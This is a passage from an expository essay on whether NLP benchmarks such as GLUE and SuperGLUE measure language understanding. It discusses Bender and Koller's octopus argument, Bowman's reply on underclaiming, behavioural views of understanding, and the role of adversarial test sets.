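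Finally, a benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. SuperGLUE's organisers require entrants to submit answers to Winogender, the pronoun test, before they see any test results. Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of papers that report SuperGLUE test scores omit the Winogender results. This criterion is mainly ethical, since a system could understand language well and still be prejudiced, but it also bears on validity. If changing "he" to "she" changes a model's answer about who found a fault, the model isn't relying on the meaning of the sentence. Bowman reported in 2020 that irrelevant gender cues were ten times as likely to confuse T5 as to confuse people.

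### Whether a system can learn meaning from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, raise a problem that better data would not solve. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I,

where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the purposes for which people use the expressions. The expression "Open the window!" goes with a wish about a real window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A language model that learns only to predict text sees members of E and never the pairs, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn M, however much text it reads.

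They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It can make small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send back a stock compliment because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. It also can't help when she asks how to fight off a bear with sticks.

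This argument is weaker against GLUE scores than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller say explicitly that it does not apply to systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the labels specify how the meanings of texts are related. Almost all GLUE entries are fine-tuned on such labels. Bender and Koller also call SuperGLUE a good step, since a system that grasps meaning should do well on many tasks.

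They still doubt that text-only tests can measure understanding. If a system trained only on text ever translated accurately, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By the same reasoning, a system could answer every BoolQ question correctly without connecting the word "Pepsi" to any drink.

Bowman replies in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that Bender and Koller's argument is sound under some common definitions of meaning but makes no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in text. Bowman points out that a translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone, use it to interpret each sentence, and still count as working without meaning. Some later papers cited Bender and Koller as if they had shown a defect in current models. One used their conclusion to motivate a new training technique, although its models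 would still have learned from form alone.

It is also unclear how much real training text is pure form. Public code includes tests that list inputs with the correct outputs, which give information about what the programs do. Bender and Koller accept this but argue that a learner can use the information only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret such tests. Experiments could test whether a language model can do this unaided.

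Bender and Koller also use the octopus story to make a prediction about behaviour. They tried the bear request on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat models give sensible advice in such cases, so the failure was not a lasting limit of this general type of system. But the chat models' success doesn't refute a claim about learning from form alone, because developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images.

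The dispute grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the dispute, describes the reaction to the claim as "sometimes outright confusion".

### Understanding as a matter of degree

Others judge understanding by what a system can do. This view goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine can be said to think if a judge can't tell it from a person in written conversation. On this view, a system understands more the more widely and reliably it responds to language appropriately. The linguist Christopher Potts, who holds a related view, sees much evidence that language models are learning to map words to concepts that people would recognise, and says in Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* that they are "on the road to true understanding". Potts adds that understanding would not make them trustworthy, just as it doesn't make people trustworthy.

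On this view, a correct answer about Barq's is a small piece of evidence of understanding. The evidence is stronger if the model also answers correctly when given the twin passage, when the question is reworded, and when the question is about a drink it has never read about. GLUE scores measure breadth across a few tasks but show little about robustness, so they should be considered together with results from HANS and AdvGLUE.

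The standard objection is John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rule books. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese. Someone convinced by the example will want to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

Looking inside a model doesn't settle the question either, at least with the methods Bowman described in 2020. Bowman and colleagues tested whether BERT had learned where words like "any" can occur. English allows "I see kids who are not eating any cookies" but not "I see any kids who are not eating cookies". Depending on the test, BERT's knowledge of this rule appeared perfect, good but imperfect, or not far above chance.

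Bowman also warns against understating what models can do. Researchers still cited a 2017 study as evidence about neural networks in general. In that study, a distracting sentence made question-answering systems fail. On one of its test sets, the best 2017 system had an F1 of 39, BERT had 64, and XLNet, a 2019 model, had 69. In a sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

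Test sets built from a model's mistakes add to the problem, because as long as a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same method would work on a careful person, since annotators disagree. Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to make it fail. By this rule, anyone who cites the HANS result should say that it describes BERT in 2019, and anyone who cites BERT's AdvGLUE score should say how the test was built. Bowman is partly concerned that people who can see that a system works for them will stop listening to researchers who insist that it understands nothing, even when those researchers warn of real harms.

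### What evidence could settle

Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. If a system trained only on text answered every BoolQ question, every twin and every rewording correctly, Bender and Koller would still deny that it understood, while someone who judges by behaviour would say that it did. They would agree about everything the system does, so no benchmark result could settle their disagreement.

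Raji and colleagues' disagreement with the benchmarks' creators is partly about what "general" covers. Nobody can draw a fair sample of tasks until people agree on that. Once they do, whether success on the sample carries over to tasks outside it is an empirical question.

The benchmarks' creators claim that the scores track progress. Researchers can test this without defining meaning, by checking whether systems with higher scores also do better on new data. GLUE-X supports the claim for comparisons between models. McCoy and colleagues found a counterexample when they retrained BERT and its improvement hardly showed in its MNLI score.
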